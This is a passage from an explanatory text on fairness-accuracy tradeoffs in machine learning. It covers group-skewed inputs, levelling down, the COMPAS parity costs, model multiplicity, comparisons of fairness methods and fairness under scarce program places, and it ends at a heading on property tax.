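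## When the available information forces a conflict

A designer who wants equal errors across groups sometimes has to make predictions worse for everyone. Liang and colleagues show that whether this is necessary depends on the information the model can use. They take the label and the loss function as given and work out which combinations of group errors a designer can reach.

### Plotting models by their group errors

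Suppose one model has to serve two groups, red and blue. We can plot each available model as a point, with its red error on the horizontal axis and its blue error on the vertical axis. Models closer to the corner where both errors are zero are more accurate. Models on the diagonal have equal errors, and the gap between the errors grows with distance from it. The designer can also mix two models by tossing a coin for each person to decide which one to use, which gives errors halfway between theirs.

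Three points on this plot matter most. Red's best point is the model with the lowest error for red, blue's best point is the model with the lowest error for blue, and the fairest point is the model with the smallest gap between the two groups' errors. Red may still have a lower error than blue at blue's best point.

One model beats another if its error is no higher for either group, the gap between the two groups' errors is no wider, and at least one of these three numbers is lower. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the available models that no other available model beats. Each of them is the best choice for some designer who accepts this rule, so the rule alone does not determine which one to choose.

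Inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error at its own best point. They are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error at both. (When both groups' errors are equal at a best point that they share, the inputs count as balanced.) Liang and colleagues prove that the frontier takes one of two shapes:

- With balanced inputs, it runs from red's best point to blue's best point, and any move along it lowers one group's error and raises the other's.
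- With skewed inputs, it also continues from the worse-off group's best point to the fairest point. Along this extra stretch, the gap shrinks only as both groups' errors rise.

The lender with a single cut-off illustrates the balanced case. Suppose its errors are as follows:

| Cut-off | Red error | Blue error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (best for red) | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 55 | 14% | 14% | 0 points |
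| 50 (best for blue) | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

Red has the lower error at one end and blue at the other, so their errors must be equal somewhere in between. The lender can close the gap completely without making both groups worse off.

Now suppose red has the lower error even at blue's best point. Blue's error cannot fall any further, so the gap between the two errors can narrow only if red's error rises by more than any increase in blue's.

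Skew can arise when the same features predict outcomes less reliably for one group. If the groups are equally predictable but follow different patterns, the inputs are balanced. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show how to weigh these two differences against each other in linear models that use squared error. Suppose each group's best model leaves an average error of 4 for red and 9 for blue. If using blue's best model adds 6 to red's error, red's error is 10, above blue's 9, and the inputs are balanced. If it adds only 3, red's error is 7, below blue's 9, and the inputs are skewed. So the inputs can be balanced even when one group's data is noisier, provided the groups' patterns differ enough.

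### A test that is noisier for one group

An example from Liang and colleagues shows how harmful skew can be. We can describe it as a blood test given to 100 red and 100 blue patients, with half of each group ill. The test is right about every red patient but only 60% of blue patients, and the model isn't given the patient's group. A designer can narrow the gap in accuracy between the groups by replacing some of the test results with coin tosses.

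| Share of results ignored | Red errors | Blue errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Both groups do best when the model follows the test, so every move along the frontier away from that point raises errors for both. The designer can equalize errors only by discarding the test, which causes 60 more mistakes, ten of them about blue patients, the group that was already worse off.

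The same thing happens in more complicated cases. When the designer is free to choose any rule, they move along the frontier by reversing decisions for one type of patient at a time. With skewed inputs, the designer first reverses the decisions on which the two groups' interests conflict. To go further, the designer has to reverse decisions on which their interests agree, which harms both groups. The designer starts with those reversals that harm the better-off group most relative to the harm they do to the other.

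A better test for blue patients would avoid much of this. If it were right about 90% of them, following it would lead to 10 mistakes instead of 40, and the gap would fall by 30 points without hurting anyone.

### Which designers would raise both errors

A utilitarian designer would never move along the stretch where both groups' errors rise, because total error rises too. If red has the lower error throughout, a Rawlsian designer wouldn't either, because the Rawlsian minimises blue's error, which is already lowest at blue's best point. An egalitarian designer would continue to the fairest point.

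The Rawlsian and the egalitarian agree when the inputs are balanced. In the lending example, both would choose the cut-off of 55, which makes the groups' errors equal and keeps the highest error as low as possible. They disagree about group errors only when the inputs are skewed, so whether a designer has to choose between them can depend on the data.

Many designers care about both errors and gaps. Suppose one of them minimises

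red error + blue error + g × gap,

where g is the weight on the gap. If red's error rises by one point and blue's by s points, the gap narrows by 1 − s points. The change is worth making only if

g > (1 + s)/(1 − s).

In the blood test example, s is 0.2, so the designer should ignore the test if g is above 1.5 and follow it if g is below that. With the better test, s is 0.8, and the designer should ignore the test only if g is above 9. The Rawlsian corresponds to g = 1, because the two errors plus the gap add up to twice the higher error. Since s is never negative, only a designer with g above 1 could have a reason to raise both errors.

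Some people do have such preferences. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits in which 31% of subjects chose more equal payoffs even when another option would have left someone better off and no one worse off. But the subjects were dividing payoffs between individuals, and someone who prefers equal payoffs might not want a hospital to ignore a useful test.

### Two health datasets

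In a 2024 working paper, Liang and colleagues looked for skew in two health datasets. The first was the hospital data Obermeyer and colleagues used to study racial bias. The model's task was to predict which patients would have more than six active chronic illnesses the following year.

| Model | Error for Black patients | Error for White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best for Black patients | 4.2% | 1.9% |
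| Best for White patients | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Predict that nobody will be this ill | 6% | 2% |

White patients had the lower error under both of the first two models, so the inputs were skewed in their favour. The researchers estimated the frontier for linear models, and most of it was the stretch where both errors rise. The fairest linear model made more mistakes overall than predicting, without any information, that nobody would be this ill.

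The gap does not necessarily mean the hospital had worse information about Black patients. The outcome was about three times as common among them, so predicting that nobody would be this ill gave them an error rate four percentage points higher than that of White patients. Using the data lowered the error rate for Black patients by up to 1.8 points, compared with 0.2 for White patients.

The second dataset contained 101,766 hospital records of patients with diabetes, grouped into women and men. Predicting whether a patient would return to hospital was much harder, with error rates of about 39%. But the rates were nearly identical for women and men, whichever group the researchers tried to serve best, so there was almost no conflict between fairness and accuracy.

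Separate linear models for each group barely helped a utilitarian in either dataset, or a designer who cared only about the gap. Designers who cared about both total utility and the gap gained the most.

### Should the model know which group people are in?

Regulators often cannot choose a company's model, but they can restrict its inputs. Liang and colleagues study a regulator who can remove information, make it less precise or add noise to it. The company then chooses the model with the lowest weighted sum of group errors. They ask whether the regulator should ever completely withhold a person's group from the company.

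With balanced inputs, for any result the regulator could achieve without group identity, there is a better one that uses it. This assumes that the company would rather have either group's best point than no information, and it excludes the special case where one point is best for both groups and has equal errors. In the lending example, separate cut-offs would give each group an error of 10%, compared with 14% under the fair compromise.

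With skewed inputs, withholding group identity no longer makes every regulator worse off. In the blood test example, a utilitarian regulator gains nothing from knowing patients' groups, because the company should follow the test for everyone anyway, but an egalitarian regulator still does. Without group identity, the egalitarian regulator would ban the test, and each group would have a 50% error rate. With it, they could scramble red patients' results until only 60% were right, then let the company follow the test for everyone. Each group would then have a 40% error rate. This would still be levelling down, but only red patients would be worse off than if nobody had interfered.

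Once group identity is available, other inputs become more valuable too. Under the same assumption about the company, every regulator is worse off if it completely withholds an input that could change a decision in each group. Liang and colleagues apply this to American university admissions, where the Supreme Court has ruled against considering race. Test scores predict college grades better for some groups than for others. If universities cannot take race into account, those that care enough about equal errors may have a reason to drop test scores altogether.

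These results assume that the regulator can tailor the information to each group, which the law may not allow. Even if the company's model never receives patients' group membership, two patients with identical test results could get different decisions because the regulator scrambled only one group's results.

### When a stricter fairness constraint hurts both groups

Hu and Chen show that designers can make both groups worse off without intending to. They study a linear classifier that minimises errors, subject to a limit on the disparity between groups. They assume that everyone benefits from a positive decision, such as a loan, and measure each group's welfare by the share of its members who receive a positive decision.

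Tightening the limit never reduces the classifier's loss, and over some ranges it leaves the decision-maker worse off without changing anyone's decision, so nobody gains. A tight enough limit does change some decisions, and Hu and Chen prove that these changes can lower both groups' welfare. For example, a bank that had approved 60% of men and 40% of women might approve 52% and 36% under a stricter limit. The gap would narrow by four points, but both groups would get fewer loans. Someone who always prefers the classifier with the stricter limit therefore violates the Pareto principle.

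They found the same pattern in the Adult dataset, a widely used set of American census records, with women and men as the groups. As they tightened the limit, each group's share of positive decisions sometimes rose and sometimes fell. At several points, a stricter limit gave both groups fewer positive decisions than a looser one.

The method may explain part of this. Limiting the gap in selection rates directly is computationally hard, so Hu and Chen instead limit the covariance between people's group and their distance from the classifier's dividing line. This substitute can improve while the decisions stay the same or get worse. They expect similar results from many other substitutes that researchers use. Their measure of welfare also counts every approval as a benefit, including loans that end in default.

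In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell object that many methods for making models fairer achieve parity by levelling down, and that researchers rarely justify this. They propose levelling up instead, by requiring a minimum standard of performance for every group. Suppose a screening tool detects 90% of cancers in red patients and 70% in blue patients. The designer could satisfy a parity constraint by letting the tool miss more cancers in red patients. A minimum of 80% for each group would rule that out and require the designer to find more cancers in blue patients. Without better data, the designer would have to lower the threshold for blue patients, so more healthy blue patients would have unnecessary biopsies.

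Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, offer another way to avoid levelling down, based on the medical principle "first do no harm". The decision-maker first discards every policy that could be improved for one group without making the other worse off, then chooses the fairest of those that remain. In their example, a programme has limited places, and unfairness is the gap between the groups' average benefits. The gap is zero if nobody gets a place, but their method rules this out because it wastes the places. Suppose there are 60 places for two groups of 100 people, and each place is worth 1 to someone in group A and 2 to someone in group B. The method gives 40 places to A and 20 to B, for a total benefit of 40 in each group. A utilitarian would give all 60 places to B, for a total of 120 instead of 80, so a policy that avoids levelling down can still produce much less total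 welfare than a utilitarian one.

If we apply this method to group errors with skewed inputs, it selects the point that is best for the worse-off group, which is also the point a Rawlsian would choose.

### What an egalitarian can say in reply

An egalitarian can reply that a smaller gap is worth the extra errors, but Liang and colleagues conclude that this preference can justify reducing accuracy for both groups only if the inputs are skewed. In the balanced lending example, even someone who cared only about the gap should choose the cut-off of 55 over a less accurate model with equal errors.

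Another reply is that more accurate predictions for a group can leave its members worse off. Suppose 100 red and 100 blue students apply for 50 college places, and half of each group are qualified. As with the blood test, an entrance exam is always right about red applicants but right about only 60% of blue ones. A college that knows each applicant's group can identify the 50 qualified red applicants with certainty, so it gives them all the places. Without the exam, it would have to choose at random, and about 25 places would go to blue applicants. Dropping the exam therefore makes predictions worse for both groups but leaves blue applicants better off, although the college admits only about 25 qualified students instead of 50. This reply works because the groups are competing for the same places. It would not apply to a diagnosis that one patient can receive without taking it from another.

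An egalitarian could also defend levelling down as a temporary measure. If a hospital may not use the blood test until its errors are equal, the manufacturer has a strong reason to make it work for blue patients. A utilitarian could accept this argument too. But patients are worse off while they wait, and the policy fails if nobody can improve the test.

### Limited data and unintended weights

The frontier describes what a designer could achieve with unlimited data on the available features. Real designers have to estimate their models from a limited number of people, which introduces estimation error. More records of the same kind would reduce this error but would not remove skew, since a blood test that is correct for 60% of blue patients has the same accuracy however many patients take it.

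In the October 2026 version of their paper, Fallah and colleagues study a single linear model for two groups. The designer chooses how much weight to give each group's average squared error, and the target is the model with the lowest weighted total. They show that limited data can shift errors from one group to the other while leaving that total almost unchanged.

Suppose a model predicts how many extra hours of home care people with arthritis need. The best prediction is 2 hours for red patients and 4 for blue patients, but the model must predict the same number for both. A designer who weights the groups equally should choose 3, but estimates 3.2 because of which patients happen to be in the data.

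| Prediction | Red squared error | Blue squared error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours (the target) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3.2 hours (the estimate) | 1.44 | 0.64 | 1.04 |

The average error rises by only 4%, but the error for red patients rises by 44% and the error for blue patients falls by 36%. A prediction of 3.2 is the right choice for a designer who gives red patients a weight of 40% and blue patients 60%. The actual designer ended up with the same model without deciding that blue patients matter more.

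The average changes so little because the target minimises it, and small mistakes in either direction barely change it near the minimum. But each mistake moves the prediction towards one group's ideal and away from the other's. A designer who looks only at the average will think the model is almost perfect.

Some of this is luck. In one version of the model, Fallah and colleagues show that with enough data, each group has close to a 50% chance of a lower error than it would have under the target. Both groups can't have a lower error at once, because the weighted total never falls below its minimum.

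Other effects are systematic. If people's features vary more in one group, the same mistake in the model increases that group's error more. In a simulation with 30 people from each group, the group with more varied features had a larger average increase in error. In another, one group had 50 people and the other 30, but their features varied equally and their errors rose by about the same amount. Equal numbers in the training data therefore do not guarantee that limited data will increase both groups' errors equally.

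The simulations also compared the weights the designer chose with those the finished models implied. Low weights tended to come out higher than intended, and high weights lower. All of these simulations used artificial data, so they do not show how large the shift is in practice. Fallah and colleagues also find that estimation error can shift the burden between groups in logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions.

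How a designer should collect data depends on what they already know. A lender might have application forms from everyone but repayment records for only a few borrowers. If it can learn from the forms how applicants' features vary, it should collect more repayment records from groups that have more weight, less predictable repayment or more varied features. If red borrowers have 80% of the weight and the groups don't otherwise differ, it should sample four red borrowers for every blue one. But if it has to learn about the features from the same small sample, and repayment follows very different patterns in the two groups, it should sample them more evenly, even though their weights are unequal.

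A designer may also want to compare many weights before choosing one. Fallah and colleagues prove a limit on how far the estimated models' group errors can be from their targets. With high probability, this limit holds for all possible weights at once. With large samples, halving the limit takes about four times as much data from each group.

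## Evidence from classification

Researchers who measure the conflict in practice can compare only the models they have trained. Their estimates are also hard to compare because studies measure accuracy and fairness differently.

### The cost of parity in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much public safety a court would lose by adopting a parity constraint. They selected 3,377 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data who had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent those two years out of custody without such an arrest.

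They trained their own risk model on all the available information except race. Its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS, and adding race didn't improve it. AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

They then compared four rules, each of which detained 30% of defendants. One used the same threshold for everyone. Each of the other three satisfied a parity constraint with the smallest possible loss of public safety. One of these constraints, conditional statistical parity, requires equal detention rates among defendants with a similar number of prior convictions.

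| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here means that the person would go free under the single threshold. In a court with 1,000 such defendants, statistical parity would mean jailing about 50 low-risk people and releasing about 50 riskier people in their place.

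These figures measure how much violent crime each rule prevents, but ranking the rules by accuracy gives the same order in this case. Every rule detains the same number of people, so for each extra reoffender who is released, one more person who would not have reoffended is detained.

The single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the figures were 32% and 14%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a court could reduce the harm of these mistakes without changing its predictions, for example by supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

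### Average loss and worst loss in five datasets

Rigobon measured a different conflict, between the average loss and the largest loss. He trained logistic regression models with many values of λ, the setting that shifts the designer's objective from utilitarian to Rawlsian. The five datasets were COMPAS, American census incomes, a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, credit card defaults in Taiwan, and Communities and Crime, which records violent crime by place rather than by individual.

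On COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, raising λ lowered the largest individual loss but raised the average loss. On the other three datasets, the largest loss hardly changed, so a designer who wanted to help the worst-off person would gain little by changing λ.

A model can lower its worst loss by making less confident forecasts, even if it has no more information about the worst-off person. Suppose the loss is the squared gap between the forecast and the result. A defendant who reoffends after a forecast of 10% has a loss of 0.81. If the model forecast 50% for everyone, each person's loss would be only 0.25, but the forecasts would be useless to a court.

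Rigobon also tried neural networks with one to four layers, which can fit more complicated patterns than logistic regression. On COMPAS, the average individual loss stayed about the same, but the largest loss could be much lower. For example, at an average loss of 0.2, the deeper networks had a lower largest loss. Some of the conflict in the simpler models therefore came from the kind of model and was not inherent in the data. However, Rigobon calculated these losses on the same people he had used to train the models. A flexible model can fit the peculiarities of its training cases, so the improvement might not carry over to new defendants.

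The results for racial groups in COMPAS were less encouraging. As λ rose, the groups' losses became more equal, but both the average and the highest group loss increased. Rigobon suggests that equality may leave every group worse off, and that the data may have a skew like the one Liang and colleagues describe.

### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Models that are about equally accurate can treat groups quite differently, a phenomenon researchers call model multiplicity. This matters in American law because a company whose model disadvantages a protected group may be liable if it refuses an alternative that serves its business equally well and discriminates less.

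Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, asked how far a designer could reduce disparities while giving up very little accuracy. They began with a model that predicts the more likely outcome for each person, then looked for predictions to reverse. If a person has probability p of the outcome, reversing the prediction lowers the expected number of correct predictions by

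|2p − 1|.

Reversing a prediction that has a 52% chance of being correct lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 0.04, compared with 0.90 for a prediction that has a 95% chance. Reversing decisions about borderline people is therefore the way to equalise selection rates with the least loss of accuracy.

Suppose a model selects 250 of 500 people in group A and 200 of 500 in group B. The designer could make both selection rates 45% by rejecting 25 people in A who have a 52% chance of a positive outcome and selecting 25 in B who have a 48% chance. These 50 changes would reduce the number of correct predictions by two on average, lowering accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

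Dai and colleagues could eliminate the gap in selection rates in two of their three datasets, German Credit and Heritage Health, while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. In the third, the Adult census data, eliminating the gap reduced accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models they picked at random from those within the same accuracy limit were much less fair than the fairest one, so a designer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find the fairest one.

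These losses in accuracy are far smaller than the 15 points lost to statistical parity in the earlier example of a perfect classifier. A perfect classifier has no borderline cases, so every decision reversed to achieve parity is certain to be a mistake. Parity can reduce accuracy only slightly when a model is unsure about many people, and better information can make the loss larger.

Dai and colleagues describe what is possible in principle. They allow any combination of predictions, including some that ordinary training might never produce. Their method also uses each person's group to decide which predictions to reverse, which the law may not allow.

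In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) studied retraining a model many times and keeping the least discriminatory version, which any company could do. Training involves random choices, such as which records to use, so each attempt gives a slightly different model. They trained about four million models on census and mortgage data. The largest and smallest gaps in selection rates between groups often differed by about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. The main exception was one type of model for mortgages, where choosing the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about 5%.

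Critics of such searches worry that a company could never prove it had looked hard enough. Hays and colleagues give a stopping rule that sets an upper limit, with high probability, on the average gain from training one more model. A company can stop when that limit falls below the cost of training another. In their tests, the gain had fallen to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models.

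Hays and colleagues' results may overstate what a large lender could achieve. They drew samples of only 3,000 people, and models vary more when trained on small samples. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records, and the researchers expect that retraining on that much data would produce less variation and smaller gains.

### Comparing methods for making models fairer

By 2023, researchers had published hundreds of methods that they said would improve the balance between accuracy and equal error rates. Some alter the training data and others the training process. The simplest, post-processing, leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a different threshold for each group.

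In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Cruz and Hardt compared these approaches by training 11,000 models, mostly on American census data. They measured accuracy as the share of correct predictions, and unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups in true positive or false positive rates. At every level of unfairness, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat all the other methods they tested.

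Earlier comparisons often made post-processing look worse than it was. Researchers would require it to equalise error rates exactly but allow a rival method to leave a small gap. They also compared methods that started from different models, so a method could look better at fairness only because its starting model was, say, three points more accurate. Cruz and Hardt corrected for this difference by removing the fairness constraint from each finished model, choosing new thresholds to make it as accurate as possible, and then comparing the results.

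Some fairness methods produced models that were more accurate on new data than those from ordinary training. Cruz and Hardt suggest this may be because the fairness methods used much more computing power. They also cite research in which fairness constraints improved learning from noisy labels.

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) compares five methods on Adult, COMPAS and two collections of face photographs. It plots accuracy against the gap in selection rates, a measure of statistical parity, and scores each method by the area its results cover on the plot. A larger area means a better range of options. The scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 on the celebrity photographs in CelebA and from 0.64 to 0.84 on COMPAS. A post-processing method came second on Adult but only third or fourth on the other datasets, so Cruz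 and Hardt's result may not extend to photographs or to statistical parity, neither of which their main tests used.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares methods on seven image datasets by several measures, including the gap between groups and the performance of the worst-off group. Here too, well-tuned ordinary training was often as good as the specialised fairness methods, none of which was consistently best. On several datasets, training on randomly altered copies of the images improved both fairness and accuracy, although the technique was not designed to reduce bias.

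Other results show a conflict between fairness and accuracy. In *FairSelect* (2026), several methods greatly reduced disparities between subgroups but also greatly lowered AUROC. Some combinations of methods appeared to do better, perhaps because they corrected biases that had also made the predictions worse.

The average loss of accuracy also doesn't show how each group is affected. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tests eight methods on tabular data and finds that they consistently lower selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates for the privileged group and raise them for the disadvantaged group. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose substantially in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, depending on the method. This transfer between groups differs from the levelling down that earlier studies had found with images and text. If selection is a benefit, an egalitarian has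 a much stronger case for the transfer than for levelling down, because the disadvantaged group gains from it.

A constraint can even fail to make a model fairer. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applies one post-processing method to models in eight evaluations, including bail, lending and health care. When the original gap in selection rates was above 20 percentage points, the constraint reduced disparity in 9 of 14 cases. When the gap was below five points, it increased disparity in three out of four cases. Excluding very small groups or choosing the thresholds on separate data reversed all five failures in the large-gap cases. Thresholds that equalise selection rates in the training data may not do so for new people, and if the original gap was small, the error can exceed the improvement.

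### How to read a tradeoff curve

Studies like these often plot each model's accuracy against its unfairness and draw a curve through the best ones. The curve appears to show that fairness costs accuracy, but the method of drawing it guarantees that appearance. Suppose a researcher has three models:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10 points |
| B | 84% | 6 points |
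| C | 83% | 8 points |

B is better than C on both measures, so the researcher discards C. Of the two remaining models, the more accurate one is less fair. This must happen whenever more than one model remains, because the researcher discards any model that another beats on both measures. Three models with randomly chosen scores could produce the same pattern.

The size of the tradeoff is more informative than its direction. In this example, moving from A to B lowers accuracy by one point and narrows the gap by four. If the researcher had only A and C, it would appear that narrowing the gap by just two points requires losing two points of accuracy. Finding B shows that most of that loss is avoidable. Apart from measurement error, a curve therefore gives an upper limit on how much accuracy must be lost to reach a given level of fairness. Someone may later find a model that does better, as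 Rigobon did on the training data when he replaced logistic regression with neural networks.

Proving that a conflict is inherent requires an argument that covers every possible model. Zhao and Gordon's bound meets this requirement because it holds however the model is designed. Sakata and Fukuchi similarly define the true frontier as the best results any classifier could achieve, but calculating it requires people's true probabilities, which researchers have to estimate.

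Even the true frontier depends on the label, the features and the definition of fairness. Researchers can find out where a conflict comes from by changing one of these at a time, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the label of the health-cost algorithm. If better features reduce the conflict, some of it came from missing information.

### A medical case in which better inputs helped

In kidney medicine, a conflict between fairness and accuracy came partly from missing information. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. They use the estimate to classify the stage of kidney disease and to decide when a patient can join the transplant waiting list. Until 2021, the standard American equation gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex. An overestimate can delay treatment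 or a transplant.

Simply removing the race adjustment would have made the equation underestimate Black patients' kidney function, which can also do harm, for example by ruling out a drug they need. Researchers instead fitted a new equation without race. With creatinine alone, it tended to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in everyone else. Adding a second substance from the blood, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate, meaning closer to a direct measurement of kidney function, and fairer, meaning that the typical error was more similar between the groups. A task force of American kidney organisations recommended the equation without race in 2021 and called for wider use of cystatin C.

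### Cooper and Abrams's critique

Collecting information about people can harm them, though it can also help, as a blood test may help a patient. Cooper and Abrams criticise proposals to make models fairer by collecting extra data about disadvantaged groups, because some of these groups already face more surveillance than others and the proposals would add to it without affecting privileged people. The same question can also carry different risks for different people. For instance, a transgender person may face discrimination after answering a question about gender that poses no risk to most people.

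This is one of four assumptions that Cooper and Abrams find in research on the tradeoff. The others are that fairness and accuracy are naturally opposed, that fairness means mathematical equality, and that researchers can measure both without considering history. Against the assumption that fairness means equality, they cite affirmative action, which treats applicants differently to correct for unequal opportunities. A parity measure based only on the present decision can't reflect that purpose.

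Their objection about history is that if past discrimination has skewed the labels, the curve partly plots fairness against unfairness, which trade off by definition. They also object that studies ignore later effects. The Broward County analysis, for example, considers only the immediate effects of detention, although jailing someone now might make a later arrest more likely.

These are good reasons to distrust a curve presented without its assumptions, but not to dismiss every curve. Cooper and Abrams recommend that researchers state their ethical assumptions and vary them, as they would mathematical ones, to see whether the conclusion still holds. They doubt that this will always be enough, and suggest that the field may need to reconsider the idea of a tradeoff altogether. But a court choosing between two rules still needs to know what each would do, even if it doesn't call the difference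 a tradeoff.

Their advice can turn a dispute about labels into a question that evidence could answer. Suppose statistical parity would free 50 black defendants with a 40% recorded risk of violent reoffending and jail 50 white defendants with a 30% recorded risk. At those rates, 20 of the black defendants and 15 of the white defendants would reoffend on average, so parity appears to free five more violent reoffenders. But if the records captured all the black defendants' violent reoffending and only three-quarters of the white defendants', the true risk would be 40% in both groups, and parity would not increase the expected number of violent reoffenders freed. If the records missed less than a quarter of the white defendants' violent reoffending, parity would still increase that number.

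Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research in which the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes matched both victims' reports and offenders' self-reports. This match makes such a large recording gap unlikely for violent crime and suggests that at least some of the trade-off they measured is real. They consider arrests for minor offences more vulnerable to biased policing, so a similar estimate based on those arrests would be much less reliable.

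## Evidence from allocation

Most of the classification studies set no limit on how many people a model could select. But a programme with 500 places has to rank people and help the top 500, so giving one person a place means refusing another. Similarly, if a county has to raise a fixed sum in property tax, lowering one homeowner's bill means raising the bills of the rest.

### Ranking people for a fixed number of places

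Such programmes usually judge a model by its precision (positive predictive value). If 300 of 500 places go to people who need help, precision is 60%. Replacing one of those 300 with someone who doesn't need help adds a false positive and a false negative, so precision, the true positive rate and overall accuracy all fall. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) point out in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* that when the number of places is fixed, the model that does best on one of these measures does best on all three.

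A classifier that is fair at its usual threshold may not stay fair when a programme moves the threshold to fit its budget. In *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) applied several standard fairness methods to the Adult census data and found that the gap in selection rates between groups varied widely with the share of people selected. Rodolfa and colleagues trained a model to have equal false negative rates, but selecting its 500 highest scores gave a result no more equal than selecting the top 500 from an unconstrained model.

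Scarcity also makes the choices of Rawlsian and egalitarian designers more alike. Suppose a programme reaches 18% of the people who need help in group A and 12% in group B. Moving places from A to B helps the worse-off group until the two rates are equal, after which A becomes the worse-off group. Goethals and colleagues prove that doing the best for the worst-off group makes the groups equal, provided that giving a group more places always reduces its harm. Leaving places empty to achieve equality would still be levelling down.

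### Four public programmes

Rodolfa and colleagues measured how much such moves reduced accuracy in four settings. The first three came from work with government agencies, and the researchers devised the fourth from public data.

| Setting | Outcome predicted | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | White and non-white people |
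| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 500 | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| Support for students in El Salvador | Not returning to school the next year | 10,000 | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
| Help for American teachers' crowdfunding requests | Request not fully funded within four months | 1,000 | Schools with more and less poverty |

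They measured fairness as the ratio between the groups' true positive rates. They argue that the main harm in a programme that offers help is failing to reach someone who needs it, so people in need should have the same chance of a place whatever their group.

The adjustment simply gave each group its own cut-off, chosen to equalise true positive rates while keeping the total number of places the same. The cut-offs were set using one period's data and tested on a later period, as they would have to be in a real programme.

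Before the adjustment, the Kansas model's true positive rate was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people. In El Salvador, the disparity was as large as 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting. A one-point loss would mean reaching five fewer people in need in Kansas, or 100 fewer students in El Salvador.

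None of the changes in precision was statistically significant. That alone is weak evidence that precision didn't fall, because each test covered only five to ten periods and could easily have missed a modest loss. The small size of the changes is stronger evidence. Precision was also measured against the labels as recorded, and a jail booking depends on the police as well as on the person.

More complicated methods did no better. In Kansas, the researchers tried using the best model for each racial or ethnic group and combining the results. This worked less well for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population, probably because a model can look best on a small group by luck. When the researchers resampled the data to make the Hispanic share larger than 20%, the combined model became competitive with a single adjusted one. The county also could not have solved the problem by choosing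 the fairest of the models it had trained, because every unadjusted model had a significant disparity in an initial test.

### Why the loss was small

The loss depends on how many places move and on how much less likely the new people are to need them:

loss of precision = share of places moved × average fall in the chance of need.

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups need help. A programme gives 300 places to group A and 200 to group B, with a precision of 60% in both, so it reaches 180 people in need in A and 120 in B. The programme uses the same cut-off for both groups, so people close to it have about the same chance of needing help in either group. If the 60 lowest-ranked people selected in A have a 51% chance on average, and the next 60 in B have a 49% chance, moving 60 places from A to B makes the true positive rates equal. The programme then reaches about one fewer person in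 need, and precision falls from 60% to 59.8%. If the chances were 55% and 45%, the same move would reach six fewer people in need and lower precision to 58.8%.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy is small because places are scarce. Near the top of a ranking, many people just below the cut-off also need help, so moving a few people across it can close the gap. With more places, the cut-off would be further down the list, where fewer people need help, and closing the same gap would mean moving more people. They also expect a larger loss when the available information predicts need less well in one group than in another. They did not test either hypothesis.

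Goethals and colleagues only partly agree. They measured the loss of precision on six datasets, selecting from 1% to 100% of people. On four of the datasets, the loss was greatest when few people were selected. They conclude that the loss can be negligible under severe scarcity, but only if the base rate is much higher than the share of people selected and the model predicts well. The programme in El Salvador seems to fit that description, since it could help about 3% of students and 25% were likely to drop out.

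Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the loss of accuracy. Suppose a programme can help 1% of people and 25% need help. Even a perfect list reaches only 4% of those in need, so replacing everyone on it can lower the true positive rate by at most four percentage points. But precision, the share of people on the list who need help, could fall from 100% to zero. Scarcity therefore keeps any loss in the true positive rate small, however far precision falls.

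A programme can sometimes equalise selection rates between groups by adding places, without taking any away from anyone. Suppose it has 100 places for 1,000 people, 200 of whom belong to a disadvantaged group. In the worst case, all the places go to the other 800 people, a selection rate of 12.5%. Adding 25 places for the disadvantaged group would give it the same rate. Equalising true positive rates, the share of people needing help who are selected, could require many more places. If the model ranks a group badly enough, the programme might have to select everyone in the group to reach those who need help.

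### Sharing out a property tax

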